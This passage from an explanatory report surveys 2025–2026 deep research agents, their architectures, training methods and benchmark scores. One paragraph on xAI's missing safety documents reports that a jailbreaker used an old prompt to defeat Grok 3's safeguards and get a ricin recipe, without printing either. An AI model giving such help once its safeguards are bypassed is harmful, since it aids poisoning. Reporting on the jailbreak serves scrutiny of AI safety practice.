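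The agents rank differently on other tests. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects results from several later benchmarks. On one of them, Super Research, Perplexity's agent scored 28.26 for coverage and OpenAI's scored 23.44.

Perplexity later changed models, and in February 2026 it released an advanced version of Deep Research. The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity releases an advanced Deep Research version* (2026) covers the release and DRACO, a research benchmark that Perplexity published with its grading rubrics. Srinivas announced that the new version scored 79.5% on Google's DeepSearchQA, compared with 76.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 71.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Deep Research Advanced Version Launched, Offers Accuracy and Higher Usage Limits*.

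Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Perplexity's changelog listed Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as the models behind the product. If the 79.5% score came from Opus 4.5, Perplexity's search and scaffold had added about three points to a rival's model. Within a year of starting with a free Chinese model, Perplexity had switched to a paid American one while keeping its search product and customers.

### xAI's DeepSearch

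Elon Musk's xAI presented DeepSearch on 17 February 2025, together with its new Grok 3 model. DeepSearch searched the web and posts on X, Musk's social network. While it worked, a side panel showed users its reasoning and linked to the websites it was using, according to Built In's *Elon Musk’s New Grok 3 Model Just Launched*.

DeepSearch was for people who wanted an answer quickly. xAI called it "lightning-fast" and promised a "concise and comprehensive report". Its three showcase questions were what would have happened to someone who bought Tesla shares in 2011, how X users were reacting to Grok 3, and which online mathematics resources would suit a child, whereas OpenAI's examples had included specialist chemistry. Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSearch's reports were less detailed than Google's and OpenAI's, although *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes all three as detailed. Even Deeper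 Search, the more thorough mode that xAI added later, averaged only eight supported citations per report in DeepResearch Bench and scored slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an ordinary search tool.

Access to X was the part of DeepSearch that rivals could not easily copy. It would be most useful for breaking news and public reactions, because posts about them appear before articles do. But at launch DeepSearch rarely cited X unless the user asked it to.

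That observation comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had early access and spent about two hours with Grok 3. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Karpathy's notes in *Go Grok Yourself*. Karpathy gave DeepSearch six questions from his recent Perplexity searches. It did well on four, including why Palantir's shares were rising and which toothpaste the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson uses. It failed on the other two, which asked what the cast of a Korean dating show are doing now and which speech-to-text program Simon Willison had mentioned using.

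Karpathy caught xAI's DeepSearch inventing web addresses and stating doubtful facts without a citation. He judged it about as good as Perplexity's agent but less thorough and reliable than OpenAI's. The Decoder criticised DeepSearch for omitting xAI from a list of major AI laboratories, though Karpathy noted that OpenAI's agent had made the same mistake.

Another early user, Roy Watts, asked all three agents for health technology events in New York that March. His ranking was the same except that he put Perplexity ahead of xAI. DeepSearch looked at about 110 sources and presented its results very well, but it missed most of the events the others found. Two people's trials are weak evidence, but the later benchmark gave the same ranking.

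xAI did not publish a score for DeepSearch. Its announcement has plenty of scores for Grok 3, including 93.3% on a new mathematics competition (by majority vote over 64 attempts), but none of them measures web research. The closest is a test of finding information in long documents, on which Grok 3 got 83.3%. The model had a context window of one million tokens, as large as the one that Google's agent used at launch.

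xAI owned its model and the Memphis data centre that trained it, so it didn't have to wait for anyone else's release. Its announcement describes Grok 3 models with code tools and internet access learning to look for missing information and adjust their approach. That sounds like OpenAI's training on research tasks, but xAI gave no details, and it may have meant only that the model could use tools. DeepSearch was also not cheap. X doubled the price of the subscription that included it, Premium+, to $50 a month.

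### xAI's missing safety documents

xAI released Grok 3 without a system card, which xAI calls a model card. In the launch announcement, xAI mentioned that it had published a Risk Management Framework the week before, but did not say whether it had applied the framework to Grok 3. The framework was a draft, and the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

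There was reason to want evidence about Grok 3's safety. The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator reported that an old prompt had defeated the model's safeguards on the first try, and that it had then given him a recipe for the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the recipe would have worked. OpenAI, in its tests of deep research, had at least tried to measure how much its agent could help someone with such a project.

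xAI released its next major model, Grok 4, in July without a safety report either, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes. xAI (2025) dated its updated framework, which covers malicious use and loss of control, 20 August. The critical review *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the company's first model card came out with it, and argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk. DeepSearch had by then been available for six months.

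Mowshowitz saw a similarity to OpenAI, which had not treated a release to $200-a-month subscribers as a full release either. But OpenAI published its safety tests within weeks.

### Microsoft's Researcher

Microsoft (2025) announced Researcher on 25 March as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Researcher combined OpenAI's deep research model with Microsoft's own search and the code that coordinates the assistant's work. OpenAI did not let developers in general build on deep research until June.

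Microsoft's main addition was access to private information. Researcher could read a customer's emails, meetings, files and chats as well as the web, and connect to outside services such as Salesforce. Someone preparing for a client meeting could ask it for a report on all the work done for that client and any recent news about them. A rival's agent would need the same access to write that report, however well it searched the web.

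Microsoft began offering Researcher to customers with a Copilot licence in April, through a programme for trying unfinished features, and later opened it to all of them. Ohio State University's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot agents available* (2025) lists a combined limit for staff of 25 queries a month across Researcher and a companion agent for data analysis. Perplexity allowed 500 queries a day.

In the announcement, Microsoft promised better quality and accuracy but gave no score, so it's unclear whether its additions made OpenAI's agent better at research or only gave it access to more sources. Microsoft's researchers had built Magentic-One a few months earlier, but the company evidently preferred to base a commercial product on a model that OpenAI had already trained for the job.

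### Anthropic's Research

Anthropic was late partly because its chatbot, Claude, had only gained web search in March 2025, and only in the United States. On 15 April, in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), Anthropic announced a feature called Research for its more expensive plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil. Claude would run a series of searches, each building on the last, and return a cited answer in minutes. It could also search the user's Gmail, calendar and Google documents, so Anthropic offered some of the same access to private data as Microsoft, but through another company's services.

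The launch attracted less attention than the explanation Anthropic published two months later. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by six of the company's engineers, describes how several copies of Claude work on one question.

A lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, which holds 200,000 tokens and loses anything beyond that. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, and gives each a part of the question. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context window, and report back only what they have found. The lead agent can then start more subagents or write the report. Finally, a separate agent goes through the report and sources and adds citations.

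Google had handled long research with a model that had a very large context window. Anthropic's design spreads the reading over several smaller windows. Suppose five subagents each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and send back 2,000 tokens of notes. Together they read 750,000 tokens, far more than one of these smaller windows can hold, but the lead agent reads only 10,000. The weakness is that the lead agent never sees details the subagents leave out.

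Subagents can also save time. Each could use three or more tools at once, so five subagents might run 15 searches in roughly the time of one. Anthropic found that running agents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

Magentic-One and Hugging Face's 2024 agent had already divided the work between agents. Anthropic's contribution was to run many searchers in parallel in a commercial product and to explain in detail what had gone wrong. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions or kept looking for sources that did not exist. When subagents were given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

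The engineers mostly fixed such problems by rewriting the prompts. The lead agent now had to give each subagent a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. The prompts also included rules for how much work to do:

- A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.
- Complex research may need more than ten subagents.

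OpenAI had left its model to learn this kind of judgement from training, whereas Anthropic wrote it into the prompts. Prompts were quicker to change, but this approach depended on the engineers noticing each problem. For example, human testers, not the automated grader, spotted that the agents were choosing content farms over academic papers that ranked lower in search results, so the engineers added advice on source quality to the prompts.

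### What the extra agents bought

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Those models came out in May, so the result doesn't apply to the version launched in April. The 90.2% is a relative improvement, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores, so it could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%.

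The team did best on questions that divide easily, such as a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent could give each subagent some of the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and never finished the list.

All this reading is expensive. Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, and some of its advantage must come from the extra tokens.

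Anthropic more or less agrees. When it analysed results on BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. In statistics, the share of variance explained is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

where *y*ᵢ is an actual result, *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction for it, and *ȳ* is the average of all the results. An *R*² of 0.80 means that predictions from token use alone had squared errors 80% smaller than those from guessing the average every time. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%.

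This doesn't prove that using more tokens improves answers. Agents that make more tool calls usually use more tokens too, so the two effects are hard to separate. Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so upgrading the model could cost less than adding more agents to get the same improvement.

The engineers acknowledged that the design doesn't work well for most programming tasks, which don't divide neatly into independent parts, or for agents that need to share all their information, which gain little from separate context windows. In the version they described, the lead agent also could not redirect a subagent that had gone wrong, and it had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole report.

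Anthropic owned both the model and the scaffold, but it published part of the scaffold as sample prompts for other developers. In *Anthropic*, Willison wrote that he had doubted running several agents was worth the trouble until the company's explanation changed his mind. A competitor could now use the design with its own model, if its customers' questions justified using 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

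## Chinese developers and open-weight research models

Perplexity could build its agent on DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. During 2025 several other Chinese developers trained models specifically for research, and some published the weights. Outsiders could then download a model trained for research, which the open-source projects of February had lacked.

| Release | Date in 2025 | Maker | Model | Reinforcement learning on research tasks |
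|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM Rumination | 31 March | Zhipu AI | GLM-Z1-Rumination | Yes |
| DeerFlow | By 8 May | ByteDance | Doubao 1.5 Pro recommended | No, a scaffold |
| Qwen Deep Research | 13 May | Alibaba | Qwen models | Not disclosed |
| Kimi-Researcher | 20 June | Moonshot AI | An internal Kimi model | Yes |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | By 16 September | Alibaba | Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained further | Yes |
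| Step-DeepResearch | Late in the year | StepFun | A 32-billion-parameter model | Yes |

### Zhipu's AutoGLM Rumination

Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, presented AutoGLM Rumination at an event in Beijing on 31 March 2025, according to Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*. The agent searched the web as it reasoned, read many pages and wrote a detailed report with citations. It was free, while OpenAI still reserved its agent for paying users. TechNode's *Zhipu AI launches free AI agent as China's tech race heats up* (2025) calls it China's first open-access "Deep Research" tool. The description is fair if it excludes Kimi's Explorer edition, which returned answers instead of long reports.

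Zhipu claimed that its agent was better than OpenAI's, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese startup Zhipu takes aim at OpenAI with free AI agent* (2025). The article also reports that the agent helped with a Xiaohongshu social media campaign that quickly gained followers and made money. The campaign suggests that the agent could act online, but it didn't test the agent's research.

According to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches AutoGLM Rumination*, the agent's model came from a series built on Zhipu's general GLM-4 model, followed by a reasoning model called GLM-Z1 and then GLM-Z1-Rumination, which does the research. On 14 April Zhipu published the weights of a 32-billion-parameter version of Rumination. Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025) positions it "against OpenAI's Deep Research" and attributes its abilities to end-to-end reinforcement learning, with rewards based on known answers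 or rubrics. OpenAI had also used tasks graded in these two ways. The download page, Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414*, describes the rewards as rule-based, so it is unclear how much of the grading another model did.

The downloadable model has four actions: search, click on a result, open a web address, and finish. It ignores any other tools a developer offers, and the developer has to supply the search engine. It thinks and searches in English by default, even though its maker is Chinese. Zhipu's sample code ends a run after 35 turns and returns no answer if the model hasn't finished by then, whereas Jina AI's "beast mode" forced an answer.

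Zhipu claimed to have beaten OpenAI but did not publish a research score for Rumination, so the claim has little support. It had the means to test the model, since it published scores for its ordinary GLM-4-32B with search tools, including 88.1% on a sample of nearly 500 SimpleQA questions. Few people seem to have downloaded Rumination's free weights. At one point the download page showed 95 downloads in a month.

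### Alibaba's and ByteDance's products

Alibaba opened Deep Research in its Qwen chatbot to all users on 13 May, after several weeks of testing, according to Investing.com's *Alibaba’s Qwen Chat AI chatbot now features Deep Research* (2025). Qwen first prompts the user to narrow the question. Users who don't know what they want can ask it to surprise them.

Alibaba Cloud's *Deep research (Qwen-Deep-Research)* describes the developer version, which asks a clarifying question, writes an outline, searches and reads in several rounds, and writes the report. This combines OpenAI's opening question with Google's plan. The model has a context window of one million tokens and can write up to 32,768 tokens. At the listed price, an output of that length costs about 77 cents, plus a smaller charge for the input.

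On 21 October, Qwen became able to turn a report into a web page or podcast, using Alibaba's models for code, images and speech. VentureBeat's *Qwen's new Deep Research update lets you turn its reports into webpages* (2025) notes that Alibaba runs the service itself, though developers could in theory build something similar from its open models.

Alibaba released a new version, DeepResearch 2511, on 14 November, according to New Pick Network's *Alibaba Qianwen DeepResearch 2511 version officially launched* (2025). In Qwen's *Start Deep Research*, Alibaba describes several cooperating agents and the "joint optimization" of planning, searching, reading and writing. That could mean that Alibaba trained the agents together, or only that its engineers adjusted the agents' prompts as a set. Alibaba compared the new version with its July version and gave no score on a public benchmark, so there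 is no good way to rank it against Kimi-Researcher or OpenAI's agent.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released DeerFlow (Deep Exploration and Efficient Research) as open-source software. The code was public by 8 May, when it had 18 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms. DeerFlow is a scaffold around an existing model, and ByteDance recommended running it on Doubao 1.5 Pro, one of the models behind its Doubao chatbot. Several agents work through a graph of steps laid out by hand, the kind of design that Josh Tobin of OpenAI had found unreliable. A person can intervene during a run, and the software can produce a podcast from the result.

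### Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher

On 20 June, Moonshot began offering Kimi-Researcher to people on a waiting list. An average run took 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses. The agent could run several searches at once, read pages in a text browser and execute code.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) explains the agent's training in more detail than OpenAI had for its own. The company objected to hand-built workflows because someone has to rework them whenever the model changes. It also objected to training only on demonstrations, because people struggle to label long tasks and a demonstration made with one version of a tool may not suit the next. It cited OpenAI's agent as evidence that reinforcement learning on whole tasks works.

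Moonshot had software write and check most of the training tasks. Some were almost impossible to solve without a particular tool, so the model had to learn when to use it. Others required long reasoning. Moonshot removed ambiguous or incorrect questions, and tested the rest with repeated attempts to find and drop the trivial ones.

Moonshot mainly used REINFORCE, the kind of simple update rule that illustrated OpenAI's training, and added a preference for short runs. If a correct run has *T* steps and earns a reward *R*, step *i* gets

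*R* × γ^(*T* − *i*)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.95 and *R* is 1. In a correct run of 10 steps, the first step earns 0.95⁹, or 0.63. In a correct run of 30 steps, it earns 0.95²⁹, or 0.23. The model therefore learns to favour openings that lead quickly to an answer. This makes runs cheaper, but it may also discourage the model from checking an answer it has already found, since each extra step lowers the reward for the earlier ones.

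Without memory management, the agent could also fill its context window within 10 rounds. Moonshot gave it a way to keep important information and discard unneeded documents, which extended runs to more than 50 rounds. In an early comparison, a model trained with this feature used 30% more rounds and scored higher than one trained without it.

Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from an initial 8.6%, and Moonshot credited reinforcement learning for almost all of the increase. OpenAI never published this kind of before-and-after comparison. But Moonshot did not specify whether the 8.6% version had web access. If it didn't, some of the gain came from the tools, as it probably did for Perplexity's agent.

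Moonshot also reported that four attempts per question raised the score to 40.17%. If the model had the same 26.9% chance on every question, four attempts would have given 1 − 0.731⁴, or 71%. The model mostly solved the same questions each time, so rerunning a question after an unsatisfactory answer helps less than this calculation suggests.

On xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese benchmark of 100 search questions, Kimi-Researcher averaged 69% over four runs. Moonshot presented this as a win over OpenAI's o3 with search tools. Alibaba later listed o3 at 67%, and a two-point lead on 100 questions could easily be due to chance. Moonshot did not give scores for GAIA or BrowseComp.

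Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights within months. According to the company's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, the product is now called Kimi Deep Research, and users pay for it with credits, which the company refunds if a tool error makes a run fail.

### Tongyi DeepResearch

Much of what a developer needed to train a deep research model was public by the summer of 2025. Search-R1 had used reinforcement learning to combine reasoning with search. DeepResearcher trained its model on the live web, and the model learned to plan, compare sources and reflect on its own work, according to StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). WebThinker (April) aimed to enable existing reasoning models to do deep research. Alibaba's researchers published WebDancer in May, then WebSailor and WebShaper in July, with methods for writing difficult search questions automatically. Jialong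 Wu, Kuan Li and Zhengwei Tao, the lead authors on those three papers, became core contributors to Tongyi DeepResearch.

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had released Tongyi DeepResearch by 16 September, when Kellogg (2025) linked to the announcement in *Qwen Tongyi Deep Research*. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Alibaba Cloud's *The Deep Research Agent Pattern* presents the model as an example of an open model for this kind of agent. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that it soon topped Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models. The team explained its methods in October in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025).

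The model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks and sends each token through a few of them. It still needs about 61 gigabytes of memory to hold all its parameters at two bytes each, but it does roughly a ninth of the arithmetic per token that a conventional model of the same size would.

### Learning from synthetic research

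The team started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an Alibaba model trained to predict text but not to hold a conversation. Ordinary web text contains few research questions and almost no records of agents at work. The team argued that a model that goes straight from such text to agent training has to learn too many things at once, so it added a stage it calls agentic mid-training. In this stage, the model kept predicting the next token, but mostly in synthetic records of research. The team mixed in some general text to preserve the model's other abilities.

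Different programs produced different parts of these records. One collected facts about people, places and things and turned them into questions. For planning, an open-source model split each question into parts and proposed a first action. The software discarded proposals that didn't fit the facts behind the question. For reasoning, a model worked towards an answer from the question and the relevant facts, and the software filtered the results by length and correctness. The team also took steps from existing runs, generated other moves the agent could have made, and rewrote each step as a choice between the possible moves.

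The model was trained first on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then up to 128,000. It also learned to use tools in simulated databases that it could read from and write to.

For the next stage, imitation, the team needed harder questions. Its software followed links between facts to build a network, took a small part of it, and wrote a question about that part. Then it made the question vaguer, for example by merging people or things with similar attributes. The team also described questions in terms of sets. A question might, for instance, ask for the one person in both the set of chemists born in Lyon and the set of Olympic fencers. Software can add a condition to make the search harder and check that only one person still fits.

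One published example is a question about which regiment changed places with another in the 1930s. It identifies the other regiment only through a former commander, who governed a western territory and whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. This seems to be Richard Mason, who reported on Californian gold in 1848 and whose dragoons later became the 1st Cavalry Regiment. The answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment. An agent has to work out each link before it can search for the next one.

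Automatically generated questions can also be wrong. Another example, which the team describes as PhD-level, is about how the bonding changes when a methyl group replaces one of the silyl groups in trisilylamine. The printed answer involves a silicon–carbon bond, but neither molecule has one, because the methyl group attaches to the nitrogen. The answer also omits the percentage that the question requires. A model that gets the chemistry right earns no reward under an answer key like this. The team does not report how common such errors are.

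Strong open-source models, which the team does not name, then attempted the questions. The team kept only the good runs, and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch learned to imitate them as part of its early training. More than a fifth of these runs were longer than 32,000 tokens and used more than 10 tool calls.

### The reward and the update rule

Imitation only teaches a model to copy what it has seen, so the team also used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. They didn't reward formatting, because the model had already learned the format by imitation. Unlike Moonshot, the team gave no bonus for short runs.

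The update rule adapts GRPO, a method from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. The model makes *G* attempts at a question. Write *H*ᵢ for attempt *i*, |*H*ᵢ| for its length in tokens and *R*ᵢ for its reward. The training adjusts the parameters θ to increase the average, over all questions, of

(1 / Σᵢ |*H*ᵢ|) Σᵢ Σⱼ min( ρᵢⱼ *A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) *A*ᵢ )

where *A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G).

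The advantage *A*ᵢ measures how much better attempt *i* did than the average attempt at the same question. The ratio ρᵢⱼ compares the updated model's probability of producing token *j* with that of the model that made the attempt. Clipping keeps this ratio close to 1, within limits set by ε₁ and ε₂, so that no single update changes the model too much.

The team always made new attempts with the latest version of the model, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clipping had no effect. This made the formula essentially the same as REINFORCE. The team compared each attempt with the average of the others, rather than the average of all attempts. With two successes in eight attempts, this changes the pushes from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.86 and −0.29 but keeps their proportions. Every token counts equally, so a run of 60,000 tokens has six times as much influence as a run of 10,000.

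If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore began with questions that the model got right only some of the time. As training progressed, a separate process replaced questions the model had mastered with harder ones that the model had begun to get right.

The team also found that learning from every failure could make the model collapse after long training, so it left some failures out of training, such as runs that reached the length limit without an answer. Such a run may consist mostly of sensible moves, and penalizing all of them would presumably do more harm than good.

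The length limit also affected what the model learned. The team trained versions with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens on questions chosen to suit the 64,000-token limit. The 64,000-token version earned the most reward, and its runs grew longer during training. The 32,000-token version couldn't finish the hardest questions, but its runs became shorter as it learned to search more efficiently.

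After reinforcement learning, the team took a weighted average of the parameters of several model versions that had different strengths. This works only because all the versions came from the same original model. The team found that the merged model performed about as well as the best version in each area.

### Simulated and real training environments

Training on the live web is expensive because every search costs money. Search results also change from day to day, and if a search service fails during a run, the model may lose its reward for a good decision. The team therefore used three environments.

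In the cheapest setup, the model receives a task and a list of tools, then uses what it already knows to write out what it would do, without getting any response. This was enough to produce data for mid-training.

The second environment simulates the web. The team stored a 2024 copy of Wikipedia locally, built search tools for it, and wrote difficult questions answerable from the copy. The researchers could then quickly test changes to the training method. When they ran the same method on the real web, rewards rose in a very similar pattern.

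The last environment is the real web. To keep it as stable as possible, a layer of software limits the rate of requests, stores earlier results, retries after a failure and switches to a backup search service when necessary. The team concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. Its own algorithm hardly differs from the textbook version, which supports this conclusion, but the team published no comparison of algorithms.

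### A running report instead of the full history

Tongyi DeepResearch has two modes. The ordinary one is ReAct, in which the model receives every earlier thought, action and observation. The team preferred ReAct to an elaborate scaffold because it expected hand-designed structures to become obsolete as models improved.

The alternative replaces the history with a report that the model rewrites as it goes. Write *S*ₜ for the report after step *t*. In the notation of the research loop, each step is

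(*S*ₜ, *r*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) ~ π(· | *q*, *S*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The model receives the question, its previous report, its last action and the result of that action, but nothing older. It then writes an updated report, reasons about what to do next and chooses an action.

Suppose every page adds 3,000 tokens. A model that keeps the full history passes its limit of 128,000 tokens at the 43rd page. With a running report of 5,000 tokens instead, it reads about 8,000 tokens plus the question at every step, whether on page 10 or page 500. However, the model loses any detail it leaves out of the report. If it omits a date on page 4 that later matters on page 40, it has to find the page again. Anthropic's lead agent had a similar weakness because it received only its subagents' summaries.

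The short reports also make it practical to combine several runs. In the team's Heavy Mode, several agents research the same question independently, and another model produces a final answer from their reports and answers. Unlike a majority vote, this method can select one well-supported answer over several poor ones, provided the last model can identify it.

### What Tongyi's scores measure

| System | HLE | BrowseComp | GAIA |
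|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 32.9% | 43.4% | 70.9% |
| OpenAI deep research | 26.6% | 51.5% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 24.9% | 49.7% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.8% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 68.3% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 18.1% | 14.1% | 57.7% |

The figures come from Alibaba's report. Tongyi's scores are averages over three runs on 16 September 2025, with up to 128 tool calls per question. The agent could search Google and Google Scholar, open web pages, run Python and read files. When it opened a page, Jina AI's Reader extracted the text and a separate model summarised the parts relevant to the agent's goal. Someone who downloads the weights therefore needs outside services to reproduce the scores. The team published substitutes for its internal tools and found they gave the same results.

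Alibaba tested Tongyi on the 2,154 text-only questions in HLE, whereas OpenAI did not limit the test behind its 26.6% score to text questions. Tongyi's six-point lead is too large to be chance on that many questions, but some of it could come from leaving out questions with images.

The GAIA lead is weaker evidence. Alibaba says it used the full set of questions with public answers, though it counts 166 of them where other developers count 165. On a set that small, 3.5 points is about one standard error. OpenAI had blocked websites that published GAIA's answers, but Alibaba doesn't mention doing this.

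Alibaba tested Tongyi on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, where it scored eight points below OpenAI's agent, a clear gap of about four standard errors. The team still wrote that its model "consistently surpasses" systems including o3, which beat it on both BrowseComp and the Chinese version, BrowseComp-ZH. VentureBeat's *The DeepSeek moment for AI agents is here* (2025) puts Tongyi second on the Chinese version, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also scored higher there, 49.2% to Tongyi's 46.7%.

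The BrowseComp results are also the best evidence that the training worked. Claude Sonnet 4 came within three points of Tongyi on GAIA but scored less than a third as much on BrowseComp. Kimi K2, a far larger model than Tongyi, did little better than Claude on BrowseComp. The two OpenAI systems, which OpenAI had trained to browse, had the scores closest to Tongyi's. That training seems to help much more with long, difficult searches than with GAIA's questions.

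However, the report doesn't separate the effects of the training stages. The team did not publish scores for a version without mid-training or for one that stopped after imitation. It also did not disclose the number of training questions or the amount of computing power it used, so another developer would have to guess both.

Heavy Mode raised the HLE score to 38.3% and the BrowseComp score to 58.3%. The model solved 59.6% of BrowseComp questions at least once in three ordinary attempts, so Heavy Mode came close to the score it would get by making three attempts and always choosing a correct answer if there was one. Alibaba doesn't say how many agents produced the Heavy Mode scores, so it's hard to work out how much more computation the gains required.

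### Rewarding reports as well as answers

All of those benchmarks grade short answers, as did Tongyi's reinforcement learning reward. The team admitted that it was still working on making its reports faithful to their sources and useful to readers. StepFun, a Shanghai company, criticized existing agents mainly for this focus on short answers. Its researchers argued that training on questions with one correct answer produces something like an efficient web crawler, which collects scattered facts but doesn't build an argument from them.

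Step-DeepResearch, StepFun's 32-billion-parameter model, went through the same three training stages as Alibaba's (mid-training, imitation and reinforcement learning), but with different data and a different reward. StepFun took published financial reports, academic surveys and technical papers, removed the results, and asked a language model to work out what assignment could have led to each document and to reconstruct a plan from the document's structure. This gave StepFun realistic assignments, each paired with a good report. In reinforcement learning, a judge marked Step-DeepResearch's work against a checklist.

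StepFun then discarded practice runs that finished the task but strayed far from the reconstructed plan. This seems a mistake, because a research agent should change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Runs that left the plan for a good reason would have been among the most useful examples.

StepFun was more careful with its search questions. Public databases of facts are often out of date, so its software checked each fact with a new web search before using it in a question. It also avoided following links through anything with more than about 1,000 connections, such as a large country, because almost any two facts can be linked that way. StepFun then removed every question that Alibaba's QwQ-32B could already solve. That model was built on the same base model as StepFun's, so the questions it could solve required no special training.

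To teach self-correction, StepFun had a strong model attempt a question and told it when its answer was wrong. The model then reflected on its mistake and tried again, up to three times. If it eventually succeeded, StepFun removed the phrases that revealed the hint, so the model appeared to have noticed the error by itself, and trained its own model on the result. A model trained this way may learn the language of self-correction without learning to recognize its mistakes, and it won't get such hints when people use it.

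Step-DeepResearch scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research tasks, each graded on 20 to 43 expert-written criteria. StepFun describes this score as comparable to those of OpenAI's and Google's agents. Experts also preferred its reports to Kimi-Researcher's on ADR-Bench, but StepFun designed that Chinese-language test itself. StepFun's account of rival agents contains at least one serious mistake. It describes OpenAI's agent as a fixed workflow around o3-mini, but OpenAI had trained an early version of o3 on whole research tasks.

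Developers outside China worked on open-weight research models too. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, produced one called DR Tulu.

### From research models to general agents

Moonshot's next open-weight model for research, Kimi K2 Thinking, was a general-purpose model released in November 2025. It can search, browse and run code, and has a "heavy" mode for harder problems. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, roughly ten times as many as Tongyi DeepResearch uses. Anyone may download it, but few people have a computer that can run it.

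Most users would therefore pay for access. Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. The licence allows free commercial use up to 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot did not disclose the training methods or data, so outsiders got a stronger model than Kimi-Researcher but learned less about how it was made.

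Its 2026 successor, Kimi K2.5, was trained on images and text together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* shows the model rebuilding a website from a video and marking the shortest path through a puzzle. This ability could help a research agent with charts and highly visual pages, which a text browser like Kimi-Researcher's handles badly. Alibaba's team was also moving toward broader models, and had announced in the Tongyi report that its next one would be a general agent.

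## How far behind the followers were

The followers were two days, seven months or about a year behind OpenAI, depending on what they had to match. The product's function was the easiest to match. OpenAI's benchmark scores were harder, though a follower could get near them with a good scaffold and another developer's closed model. Matching those scores with an open-weight model took much longer.

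### Days to a similar product

Anthropic launched on 15 April 2025, 72 days after OpenAI's launch on 2 February. The other lags in this table are also counted in days from OpenAI's launch. Google had launched 53 days before OpenAI, so measuring from Google's launch adds 53 days to each lag.

| Follower | Days after OpenAI | Days after Google |
|---|---|---|
| David Zhang's deep-research | 2 | 55 |
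| Perplexity | 12 | 65 |
| xAI | 15 | 68 |
| Microsoft (announcement) | 51 | 104 |
| Zhipu AI | 57 | 110 |
| Anthropic | 72 | 125 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 100 | 153 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi-Researcher) | 138 | 191 |

The median launch among the seven companies came 57 days after OpenAI's. These figures measure the time between launches, not development time. Perplexity had been selling multi-step search since July 2024, and OpenAI had worked on its agent for about a year. The figures also don't account for quality, so Zhang's program of fewer than 500 lines counts the same as Anthropic's team of agents.

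### Days to a similar score with a borrowed model

Two days after OpenAI's launch, Hugging Face reached 82% of OpenAI's GAIA score using OpenAI's o1 model. The 12-point gap is more than twice its standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

H2O.ai had come closer before OpenAI launched. It announced its score of 65% on 23 December 2024, 41 days before OpenAI's 67.36%, so by this measure its lag is minus 41 days. The two scores aren't quite comparable, though, because H2O.ai's came from a majority vote.

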